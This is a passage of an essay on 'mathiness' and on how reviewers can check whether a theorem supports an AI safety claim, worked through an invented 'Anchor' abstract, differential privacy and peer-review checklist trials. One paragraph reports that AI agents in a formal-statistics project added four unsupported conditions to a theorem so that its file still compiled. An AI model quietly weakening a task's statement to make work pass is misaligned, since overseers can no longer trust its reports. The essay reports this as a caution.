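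Their other example is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. The paper includes a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, although it is mainly about non-convex problems. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. People kept using Adam because it worked well in practice, so its popularity evidently didn't depend on the theorem.

Authors can also misuse a theorem by citing it loosely. Lipton and Steinhardt mention the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Researchers often cite it to excuse methods without guarantees, but it doesn't rule out methods that have them. The popular argument from Rice's theorem has much the same flaw.

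These examples show that mathiness exists, even in the work of good researchers, but not how common it is or how often it changes a reviewer's mind. Lipton and Steinhardt deliberately chose examples from their own papers and from researchers they admire. Their explanation, which they label as speculation, is that the field's rapid growth has left it with many inexperienced reviewers, and that these reviewers are easier to fool with a spurious theorem.

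### Equation counts and AI judges

Equations do not seem to impress peer reviewers a great deal. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Among 8,586 papers from 2025, those with more equations got higher scores for their contribution, but the correlation was only about 0.04 or 0.05, depending on the method. A correlation of 0.04 means that equation counts account for less than 0.2% of the variation in scores. In 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored novelty instead, equation counts had no significant link to those scores.

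The number of tables in a paper correlated more strongly with its contribution score, at about 0.1, though few people would claim that tables impress reviewers in themselves. Papers with more equations may simply be better on average, or reviewers may be rewarding thoroughness. The measurement is also crude, because software extracted the equations from PDF files and the researchers capped the count at ten to limit errors. A count can't distinguish a theorem that supports the main claim from one that doesn't, so a strong bias towards spurious theorems could exist without showing up in these figures.

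AI models now judge mathematical writing too. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems. Human experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven AI judges also graded them. Two of the AI judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to give higher scores to proofs that were denser in LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro, whose grades were among the closest to the experts', showed no such tendency. This makes it less likely that the denser proofs were simply better, although the correlations alone can't rule that out.

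Even for Qwen and Llama, notation explains only about 3% of the variation in scores. A judge can also be unreliable without favouring notation. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and GPT-5.2 Pro still passed 38.0%. Gonzalez and colleagues say that the judges often gave credit for persuasive structure when a proof's logic was broken. Newer models have replaced these judges and may grade more accurately, but a conference using an AI reviewer should test it on flawed proofs as well as check whether it overvalues notation.

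### What a proof signals when AI can write it

Finding a correct proof used to take a person weeks or months, and someone who had spent that long on a problem had probably thought about whether it was worth solving. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, argues that this effort indirectly assured readers of the quality of the ideas behind a paper, and that AI is removing the need for it. An author can now state a theorem, ask an AI for a proof and publish the result without understanding why the proof works.

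Suppose 60% of careful papers and 10% of careless ones used to contain a correct proof. Finding one multiplied the odds that a paper was careful by 6. If AI raises these shares to 95% and 90%, a correct proof multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. The theorem is still true, and readers can be more confident that it is if a computer has checked the proof. But they can infer almost nothing from the proof about the rest of the paper.

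Effort was never a very reliable signal, though. Steinhardt presumably worked hard on the Doeblin chains, and the effort that went into Adam's theorem guaranteed neither its relevance nor a correct proof. But mathematical decoration, which used to take an author time, now takes very little.

Lehalle recommends that authors explain why they chose the problem and identify the weak and strong links in the proof. A weak link is a step that limits the result, perhaps because it assumes more than it needs to, and a strong link is a step other researchers can reuse. In the usual proof for DP-SGD, for example, the step about clipping still holds for developers who shuffle their data, but the step about random batches doesn't. If a paper separates the two, those developers can see which step they would have to replace, but an AI asked only for a valid proof has no reason to separate them.

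If a computer has checked the steps, a reader can concentrate on what the theorem states and assumes. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, learned how much can go wrong there while using AI tools to translate five classical results into Lean. One result concerns the lasso, a method for finding the few variables that matter among a large number, $p$. The proof needs a certain bad event to be rare, and an early Lean version stated that there is a constant $c$ for which

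$$\Pr[\text{bad event}] \le \frac{c}{p}.$$

This limit looks strong but is empty, because the statement allowed anyone to choose $c$ after learning $p$. If $c$ were 2 and there were 1,000 variables, the probability would be at most 0.2%, but with $c = 1{,}000$ the limit is 1, which holds for any event. The file compiled, and Lean would also have accepted a proof of the statement, because the statement is true. Coretto noticed the problem on reading it and rewrote the theorem so that the constants are fixed in advance. A vacuity check for contradictory conditions would have missed the problem, since the conditions were consistent and only the conclusion was empty.

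Others have had similar trouble with AI-written formal statistics. According to Coretto, agents in one project added four unsupported conditions to a theorem while struggling to prove it, and the file still compiled. In another project, AI agents repeatedly checked three wrong statements without catching the errors, which a human later exposed by building counterexamples.

Coretto expects authors to eventually submit machine-checked proofs with their papers, leaving referees to judge whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim and whether the result matters. Reviewers of AI safety papers could then use the time they now spend on appendices to check whether the theorem applies to the system. But a reviewer who sees "verified in Lean" may instead conclude that nothing is left to check.

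Proofs that are quick to produce can still lead to deep understanding. Coretto estimates, without having measured it, that the tools make work on new problems nearly ten times faster, and also reports learning more about familiar theorems this way than from any derivation by hand. Most of the effort went into deciding on the exact statement of each theorem.

### Theory without a present use

Formal work that supports no safety claim today can still be useful, because writing a definition or theorem out in full can expose assumptions that everyone had overlooked. The five results in Lean needed 32 mathematical conditions. The textbooks and papers stated 22 of these and left nine implicit. The remaining condition had no basis in the sources, which applied the law of large numbers at a point that depends on the data. The ordinary law, under which an average settles down as data accumulates,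 covers only points chosen in advance.

Overlooking the same distinction let bad models pass audits when the company already knew the test data. In the statistical case, the theorem was true all along and a repair was already well known. Coretto chose the five results to illustrate such problems, so the counts don't show how common the problems are.

Formal ideas can also take decades to become useful, so a reviewer who demands an immediate application to AI would reject some that later prove useful. Cryptographers introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, but producing them for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters only became practical in 2026. This year, researchers also applied the 2001 work on vacuous hardware specifications to checks on AI agents.

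A sceptic can answer that these are the successes, and that nobody lists the definitions that produced nothing useful. That is a fair reason not to expect any particular theorem to be useful, but exploratory research can be worthwhile even if most of it fails, as long as the successes are valuable enough. Lipton and Steinhardt themselves accept that high standards can keep original ideas from being published, and would rather see an idea published in a paper that doesn't follow their advice than not published at all.

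"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" recommends that authors keep speculation separate from results. It praises the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. That paper compares dropout with sexual reproduction at some length, but in a section labelled "Motivation", so readers won't mistake the comparison for evidence. Authors can label an exploratory theorem just as clearly, as Cohen did with the clean-room bound for copyright.

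## How can a reviewer tell whether a guarantee supports the safety claim?

Reviewers have less to check when authors label an exploratory theorem as exploratory. But if authors use a theorem to support a safety claim, reviewers have to compare the theorem with the claim, and existing guidance helps with only part of that comparison.

### Existing guidance

The most detailed guidance is about differential privacy. Near and Darais (2023) drafted *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for NIST. NIST published the final version in March 2025 (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), partly to help organisations judge claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could re-identify a person in a database. It keeps the draft's two main tools, a pyramid and a list of "privacy hazards".

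The pyramid shows what a privacy guarantee depends on. Epsilon is at the top, resting on the unit of protection. Below that are the correctness of the algorithms, the threat model, the security of the stored data and the way the organisation collects it. A fault in a lower layer can undo everything above it. For example, no value of epsilon will help if someone steals the raw data.

Common mistakes include comparing two epsilons that go with different deltas and writing one's own privacy code when well-tested libraries exist. Near and Darais illustrate another, a poorly chosen unit of protection, with a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to the same customer. If the unit of protection is a single sale, an attacker may still learn whether this customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200. They therefore recommend writing down pairs of situations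 that an attacker would like to tell apart, then checking that the unit of protection covers the difference.

A reviewer of a privacy claim could work through the pyramid and catch many of the problems that audits have exposed. But the guidelines are written for loss of privacy, so they don't help with a paper that applies the same definition to harmful answers.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS uses a checklist to ask authors whether they have stated all the assumptions behind their theorems and included complete proofs. Under its reviewing guidelines for theory papers (NeurIPS (2026)), correctness is the main criterion, and reviewers should weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature. A paper can meet these standards even if its assumptions are false of the system it describes. Norms are also a poor test when a whole field makes the same mistake,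 as when researchers shuffled their data but reported the epsilon for random batches. NeurIPS also asks reviewers of every paper whether its claims are well supported, but the guidelines don't explain how to find out.

A closer precedent comes from psychology. In 2005, two researchers used equations from fluid dynamics to argue that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346. The article had more than 300 citations when Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, showed that nothing justified using those equations. They explain that anyone applying differential equations to behaviour must first define the variables precisely. The researcher can then give reasons to think that the variables change smoothly, that outside factors and chance play little part, that the rate of change depends only on current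 values, and that these particular equations are the right ones. Alternatively, the researcher can guess the equations and collect data strong enough to show that they fit.

These criteria require the author to show that the mathematics applies. But they are specific to differential equations, and the option of relying on data is less useful in security because data from ordinary use doesn't show what an attacker could do.

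Engineers in some industries have to write a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) reviewed 20 papers that proposed putting such arguments partly or wholly into formal notation. None had substantial evidence that this helps. An earlier study of three safety arguments found 45 instances of faulty reasoning, such as drawing a conclusion from evidence that doesn't support it. Graydon notes that none was strictly an error of logical form, the only kind a proof checker can detect. This is a good reason for people to keep reading arguments for their meaning, but the review doesn't give a procedure for this.

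### An invented abstract

Eight checks can help a reviewer compare a theorem with a safety claim. To see how they work, consider this invented abstract:

> We introduce Anchor, the first language model system with a proof of safety. We build on differential privacy to prove that Anchor is $(3, 10^{-5})$-safe. Unlike defences that rely on testing, our guarantee holds against every attacker, including those who use attacks not yet invented. On 10,000 test prompts, Anchor gave a harmful reply only 0.1% of the time.

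The body of the paper explains that Anchor combines two models. The main model is the more capable one, and the reference model learned only from filtered data. The main model writes a reply, and software calculates how probable each model considers that reply. If the main model's probability is more than $e^3$ (about 20) times the reference model's, Anchor sends a refusal instead. The authors prove that, for every prompt $x$,

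$$\Pr[\text{Anchor's reply to } x \text{ is harmful}] \le e^{3} \Pr[\text{the reference model's reply to } x \text{ is harmful}] + 10^{-5}.$$

The last term allows for rounding errors. A reply counts as "harmful" if a particular classifier flags it. The classifier flagged 0.2% of the reference model's replies to the same 10,000 prompts.

### 1. Restate the theorem beside the claim

The reviewer writes the theorem as one sentence in ordinary language, keeping every "for all" and "there exists", and puts it next to the claim in the abstract. Any term that the paper defines for itself should be replaced by its definition. For Anchor, the sentence is:

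> For every prompt, the chance that the classifier flags Anchor's reply is at most about 20 times the chance that it flags the reference model's, plus one in 100,000.

The abstract contains a claim of safety against every attacker. The theorem does hold for every prompt, but it is only a comparison between Anchor and another model, which is not mentioned in the abstract.

Replacing defined terms matters because a word can change meaning between a proof and its conclusion. Graydon gives a short computer proof that the fictional Desert Bank is next to a river. The premises are that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and the software can't detect that "bank" has two meanings. "Safe" can cause the same problem, and "we prove that Anchor is $(3, 10^{-5})$-safe" is no longer reassuring when a reviewer replaces "safe" with "blue".

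A reviewer should worry if the safety claim covers more than the theorem does. For example, OSS-Verify's theorems are about test programs, but someone might take them to cover every program that uses the library.

### 2. Find the premise that carries the safety content

The reviewer imagines each premise to be false in turn and asks whether a dangerous system could then satisfy the theorem. The reviewer should also look for conditions that the safety claim needs but the theorem doesn't mention.

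Anchor has a condition of this second kind. The inequality holds for any reference model. If the classifier flagged everything the reference model wrote, the theorem would limit Anchor's harmful reply rate to about 2,000%, which is no limit. So the proof shows that Anchor isn't much worse than the reference model, but calling Anchor safe depends on the reference model being safe, and the only evidence for that is the 0.2% figure.

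A published method relies on a similar condition. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses $k$ models and aims for a risk comparable to that of the safest $s$ of them, without having to know which ones those are. In each round, a randomly chosen model proposes a reply. The algorithm takes the $s$ smallest of the $k$ probabilities that the models give this reply, and accepts the reply with probability

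$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

The method gives no answer if it has accepted no reply after $R$ rounds. In any one round, the chance that it proposes and accepts a particular reply is at most the average probability that the safest $s$ models give that reply. Over $R$ rounds, the risk of a harmful reply is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of those models. When $R$ is 20, this factor is almost the same as Anchor's.

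The method doesn't define a safe response, so someone has to show that at least $s$ of the models are safe. If all the models learned the same dangerous mistake from the same web pages, the algorithm will pass it on. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds that the method becomes much less secure if an attacker controls the unsafe models.

A reviewer can use Brown and colleagues' two kinds of support as a standard. The important premise needs either an argument for why it should hold or strong evidence that it does. It is a bad sign if a paper gives a long proof but defends this premise in only one sentence.

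### 3. Put in the numbers

The reviewer calculates the theorem's bound for a realistic case, then compares it with the *trivial bound*, the limit that would hold without any theorem (100% for a probability).

With a reference rate of 0.2%, Anchor's limit is

$$20.09 \times 0.002 + 0.00001 \approx 0.040,$$

or about 4% per prompt, averaged over prompts like those in the test. This is well below the trivial bound, but it is 20 times the reference model's own rate. It is also less certain than it looks, because the 0.2% comes from 20 flagged replies in 10,000. The true rate could plausibly be 0.31%, which would raise Anchor's limit to about 6%.

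An attacker will choose prompts on which the reference model does badly. If the classifier flags more than about 5% of the reference model's replies to a prompt, the right-hand side of the inequality is above 1, so the theorem rules out nothing for that prompt. The inequality still "holds against every attacker", but it places no limit on attackers who find such a prompt.

The same factor would be much more impressive with a better reference model. If the reference rate were one in a million, Anchor's limit would be about three in 100,000. Similarly, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that epsilon is hard to interpret because privacy risk is hard to estimate in context, not because the definition is flawed.

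Reviewers should also look at how the authors chose delta. Near and Darais describe a guarantee in another form of differential privacy that converts to either an epsilon of 1.45 with a delta of $10^{-2}$ or an epsilon of 4.39 with a delta of $10^{-20}$. An author who reports only the epsilon of 1.45 makes the guarantee look about three times as strong. Reviewers should be suspicious of a paper that never works out the resulting probability, particularly if the calculation takes one line.

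### 4. Look for counterexamples in both directions

Here the reviewer tries to invent a harmful system that satisfies the definition and a harmless one that fails it.

Suppose the classifier flags 6% of the reference model's replies to some jailbreak prompt. A version of Anchor that gave a harmful reply to this prompt every time would still satisfy the inequality. A system could also satisfy it while giving everyone dangerous medical advice that the classifier doesn't recognise, because that advice doesn't count as harmful under the definition.

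A system can also fail the definition without hurting anyone. For example, the classifier might flag a reply that lists household poisons for a worried parent. If the reference model almost never writes such lists, a system that often does will fail.

If a harmful system passes, the definition can't support the safety claim without some further condition. If a harmless one fails, the definition is stricter than safety requires. That strictness may be acceptable, as when near access-freeness rules out lawful parodies, or hard to justify, as when an edit fails certified unlearning because it removes a dangerous ability completely.

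A reviewer can also check whether an extreme system, such as one that never answers, would satisfy the guarantee. Such a system counts as safe under consensus sampling, as *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* acknowledges, so a safety figure for that method means little without the rate at which it declines to answer.

### 5. Compare the premises with the system that ran

A reviewer can list the theorem's premises and, beside each one, write the sentence in the methods section or the line of code that satisfies it. The reviewer has reason to question the authors if a premise has nothing beside it or if the code contradicts it, as in the shuffling mismatch.

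Suppose a reviewer reads in Anchor's appendix that the main model ran at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. If a model assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two possible next words, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. But Anchor's software still uses the original 80% when it compares the two models.

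Each such word is about 1.18 times as likely as the software assumes. Over a reply of 100 such words, these differences multiply to a factor of about 11 million, so a reply that passes the comparison can be far more than 20 times as likely as it would be from the reference model. The theorem is correct but doesn't apply to the system the authors tested. They can fix this by calculating the main model's probabilities at the temperature they actually use.

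### 6. Ask what remains after repeated or combined use

A limit of 4% per prompt may sound tolerable until someone sends many prompts. If the limit is $b$ and the prompts are independent, the theorem allows at least one harmful reply in $n$ prompts with probability

$$1 - (1-b)^n.$$

Over 100 prompts, the chance of at least one harmful reply could be about 98% for Anchor, compared with 18% for the reference model. Anchor could reach an even chance after 17 prompts, whereas the reference model would take 347.

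This is the theorem's upper bound, not a prediction. If Anchor's true rate is the 0.1% found in testing, the probability over 100 prompts is about 10%, but that reassurance comes from the test rather than the theorem.

Harm can also be spread over several replies. Anchor's factor of $e^3$ applies to each reply, so a series of three replies can be up to $e^9$, or about 8,100, times as likely as under the reference model. If the three replies together give dangerous instructions, the classifier may not flag any of them.

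Privacy guarantees have the same difficulty when the data keeps growing. *Ted is writing things*, a blog about differential privacy, describes an app that publishes statistics about its users every day. Each day's release can be private even though a daily user's total privacy loss over the years has no limit. A reviewer should therefore ask for the total privacy loss over a realistic period of use. If the authors can't give one, their claim should cover only a single use.

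### 7. Ask what would refute the guarantee

A reviewer can describe an observation that would show the guarantee does not hold for the real system, then check whether anyone has looked for it.

A reviewer could test Anchor with something similar to a privacy audit, sending one prompt 10,000 times to both Anchor and the reference model. If the classifier flagged 10 of the reference model's replies, that model's true rate would plausibly be no higher than 0.18%, and the theorem would limit Anchor's rate to less than 4%. But if the classifier also flagged 1,000 of Anchor's replies, or 10%, the guarantee would be false for the system as it runs. This audit could expose the temperature mistake even if nobody had noticed the appendix.

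The test described in the abstract wasn't a serious attempt to refute the claim. The theorem allowed about 400 flagged replies out of 10,000, and Anchor produced 10. A system could violate the inequality badly on a few unusual prompts and still get this result. A better test would search for prompts on which Anchor does much worse than the reference model.

Some guarantees can't be tested like this because nobody can recognise a failure, as with the "helpful and harmless" condition in the security game for AI. Anchor avoids this by relying on a classifier, but its guarantee then covers only what the classifier flags. For a machine-checked theorem, experiments are mostly useful for testing the premises, for example by comparing the formal model with the real program.

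### 8. Delete the theorem

Finally, the reviewer crosses out the theorem and rereads each safety claim to see which have lost support. Graydon describes a formal version of this, proposed by John Rushby, in which an assessor removes a premise from a machine-checked safety argument and reruns the proof checker to see what fails. Graydon notes that this doesn't explain how to judge evidence that is only partly reliable. A reviewer who crosses out a theorem has the same difficulty and must use judgement.

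The 0.1% figure in Anchor's abstract comes from an experiment, so it doesn't depend on the theorem. The abstract's claim of safety against every attacker lacks adequate support even with the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't help support either claim as the abstract now states it.

Deleting it would still be a loss, because it supports a claim that the authors could have made. Once they have fixed the temperature, they could write:

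> For any prompt, Anchor's probability of giving a reply that our classifier flags is at most about 20 times that of a filtered reference model, plus 1 in 100,000. The classifier flagged 0.2% of the reference model's replies to our test prompts, so the proof limits Anchor's rate to about 4% on similar prompts. In testing, Anchor's rate was 0.1%. The proof gives no protection on prompts where the reference model's rate is above 5%, and its limit weakens with repeated use.

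The theorem would be most valuable if we had independent evidence about the reference model. Suppose experts had removed every description of some weapon from its training data, and had good reason to think the model's chance of writing usable instructions was below one in a billion. If the classifier recognised such instructions reliably, the theorem would limit Anchor's chance of writing them to about one in 100,000 per prompt, even though its main model was trained on the descriptions. A test of 10,000 prompts couldn't establish a rate that low.

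### Six earlier cases

The table applies the checks to six theorems, each paired with a claim someone might base on it. For each pair, it lists the most decisive check.

| Theorem | Possible claim | Deciding check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable watermark | The watermark doesn't make the text noticeably worse | 1: the theorem covers every efficient test, including tests of quality | Supports the claim |
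| Near access-freeness | The model won't reproduce copyrighted works | 6: the limits for separate prompts add up | Supports a narrower claim, about one reply at a time |
| Certified unlearning | The model has lost a dangerous ability | 4: a retrained model may still have it | Decorates |
| Privacy proof for random batches | A model trained on shuffled data has the stated epsilon | 5: the training code doesn't choose batches as the proof assumes | Decorates |
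| Accuracy certificate on a fixed dataset | The model will be accurate for future customers | 1: the theorem is about the dataset | Supports a narrower claim, about the audit data |
| OSS-Verify | The libraries can't crash | 4: a program that reads twice can crash a library that passes | Supports a narrower claim, about the test programs |

Certified unlearning would better support the narrower claim that one person's record has little remaining influence on the model, provided the theorem's premises hold.

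### What the checks cost

Nobody has measured how long the eight checks take. Restating a theorem, putting in the numbers and deleting it require only the paper and a calculator. Comparing the premises with the code could easily take a day, and many papers don't come with code. Refuting a guarantee may take an experiment far too large to expect of a reviewer, who can still ask whether the authors have tried it. A conference short of time could start with the restatement and the numbers, since these expose most of what is wrong with Anchor's abstract.

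The checks also require a combination of knowledge that few people have. A machine-learning researcher may not notice that a cryptographic definition doesn't cover repeated use, and a cryptographer may not know what sampling temperature does. An editor could divide the checks between two reviewers.

AI may be able to help with the routine parts. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a NeurIPS experiment that prompted a language model to look for discrepancies between an author's checklist answers and the paper. A similar assistant could find where a paper states each premise. Letting it decide whether a theorem matches a claim would be risky, because language models approved the faulty statement about the Fresnel integral.

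More seriously, reviewers might use the checks to reject useful early theory. Many good theory papers would contain no answer to the questions about real systems and refutation. But the checks apply only to papers that make safety claims, so they are compatible with NeurIPS's instruction to reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments. If a paper claims too much, the best remedy is usually to correct the abstract, as with Anchor, and keep the theorem. Similarly, Graydon accepts that work on immature ideas about safety cases is necessary, but asks authors to label it as preliminary. Of the researchers in the survey, only Rushby had clearly done so.

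### Evidence from trials of reviewer checklists

These eight checks are untested, and trials of other checklists for reviewers have had disappointing results. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two randomised trials with medical journals. Half the manuscripts got the usual review. For the other half, the journal also emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often leave out, and asked them to check for each one. The researchers then counted how many of the ten items the published articles reported adequately:

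| Type of article | With the reminder | Without it | Difference (95% confidence range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of clinical trials (243 articles) | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Plans for clinical trials (178 articles) | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The reminders may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined two smaller studies, with 152 manuscripts in total, and also found no clear effect from giving reviewers a checklist.

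In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, a randomised trial, papers improved when a specialist in research methods joined the reviewers, but sending reviewers a checklist had no statistically significant effect. The journal hadn't asked reviewers to return their completed checklists, so nobody knows how many used them. Editors who adopt the eight checks should probably ask for written answers, beginning with the one-sentence theorem.

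Checklists for authors have a somewhat better record. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that reporting increased on 8 of 10 items after language-processing conferences introduced a checklist, although the figures from after the change came from the authors' own answers. About 77% of the reviewers who gave feedback found that checklist at least somewhat useful. For an earlier checklist at NeurIPS, the figure was 34%, but some of those reviewers may not have read the answers.

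*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that NeurIPS reviewers who found the checklist useful also gave papers higher scores. They may have been reviewing better papers, or a completed checklist may make a paper look more careful than it is. In the second case, authors who filled in the eight checks themselves could gain undeserved credibility.

All of these studies examined whether authors reported what they should, which is easier to check than whether a theorem supports a claim. A direct trial of the eight checks would be fairly simple. Researchers could take papers with sound claims, alter some of the abstracts to claim more than the theorems support, and give the checks to half of the reviewers. They would then compare how many altered claims each group caught, how many sound ones it wrongly rejected, and how long its reviews took.
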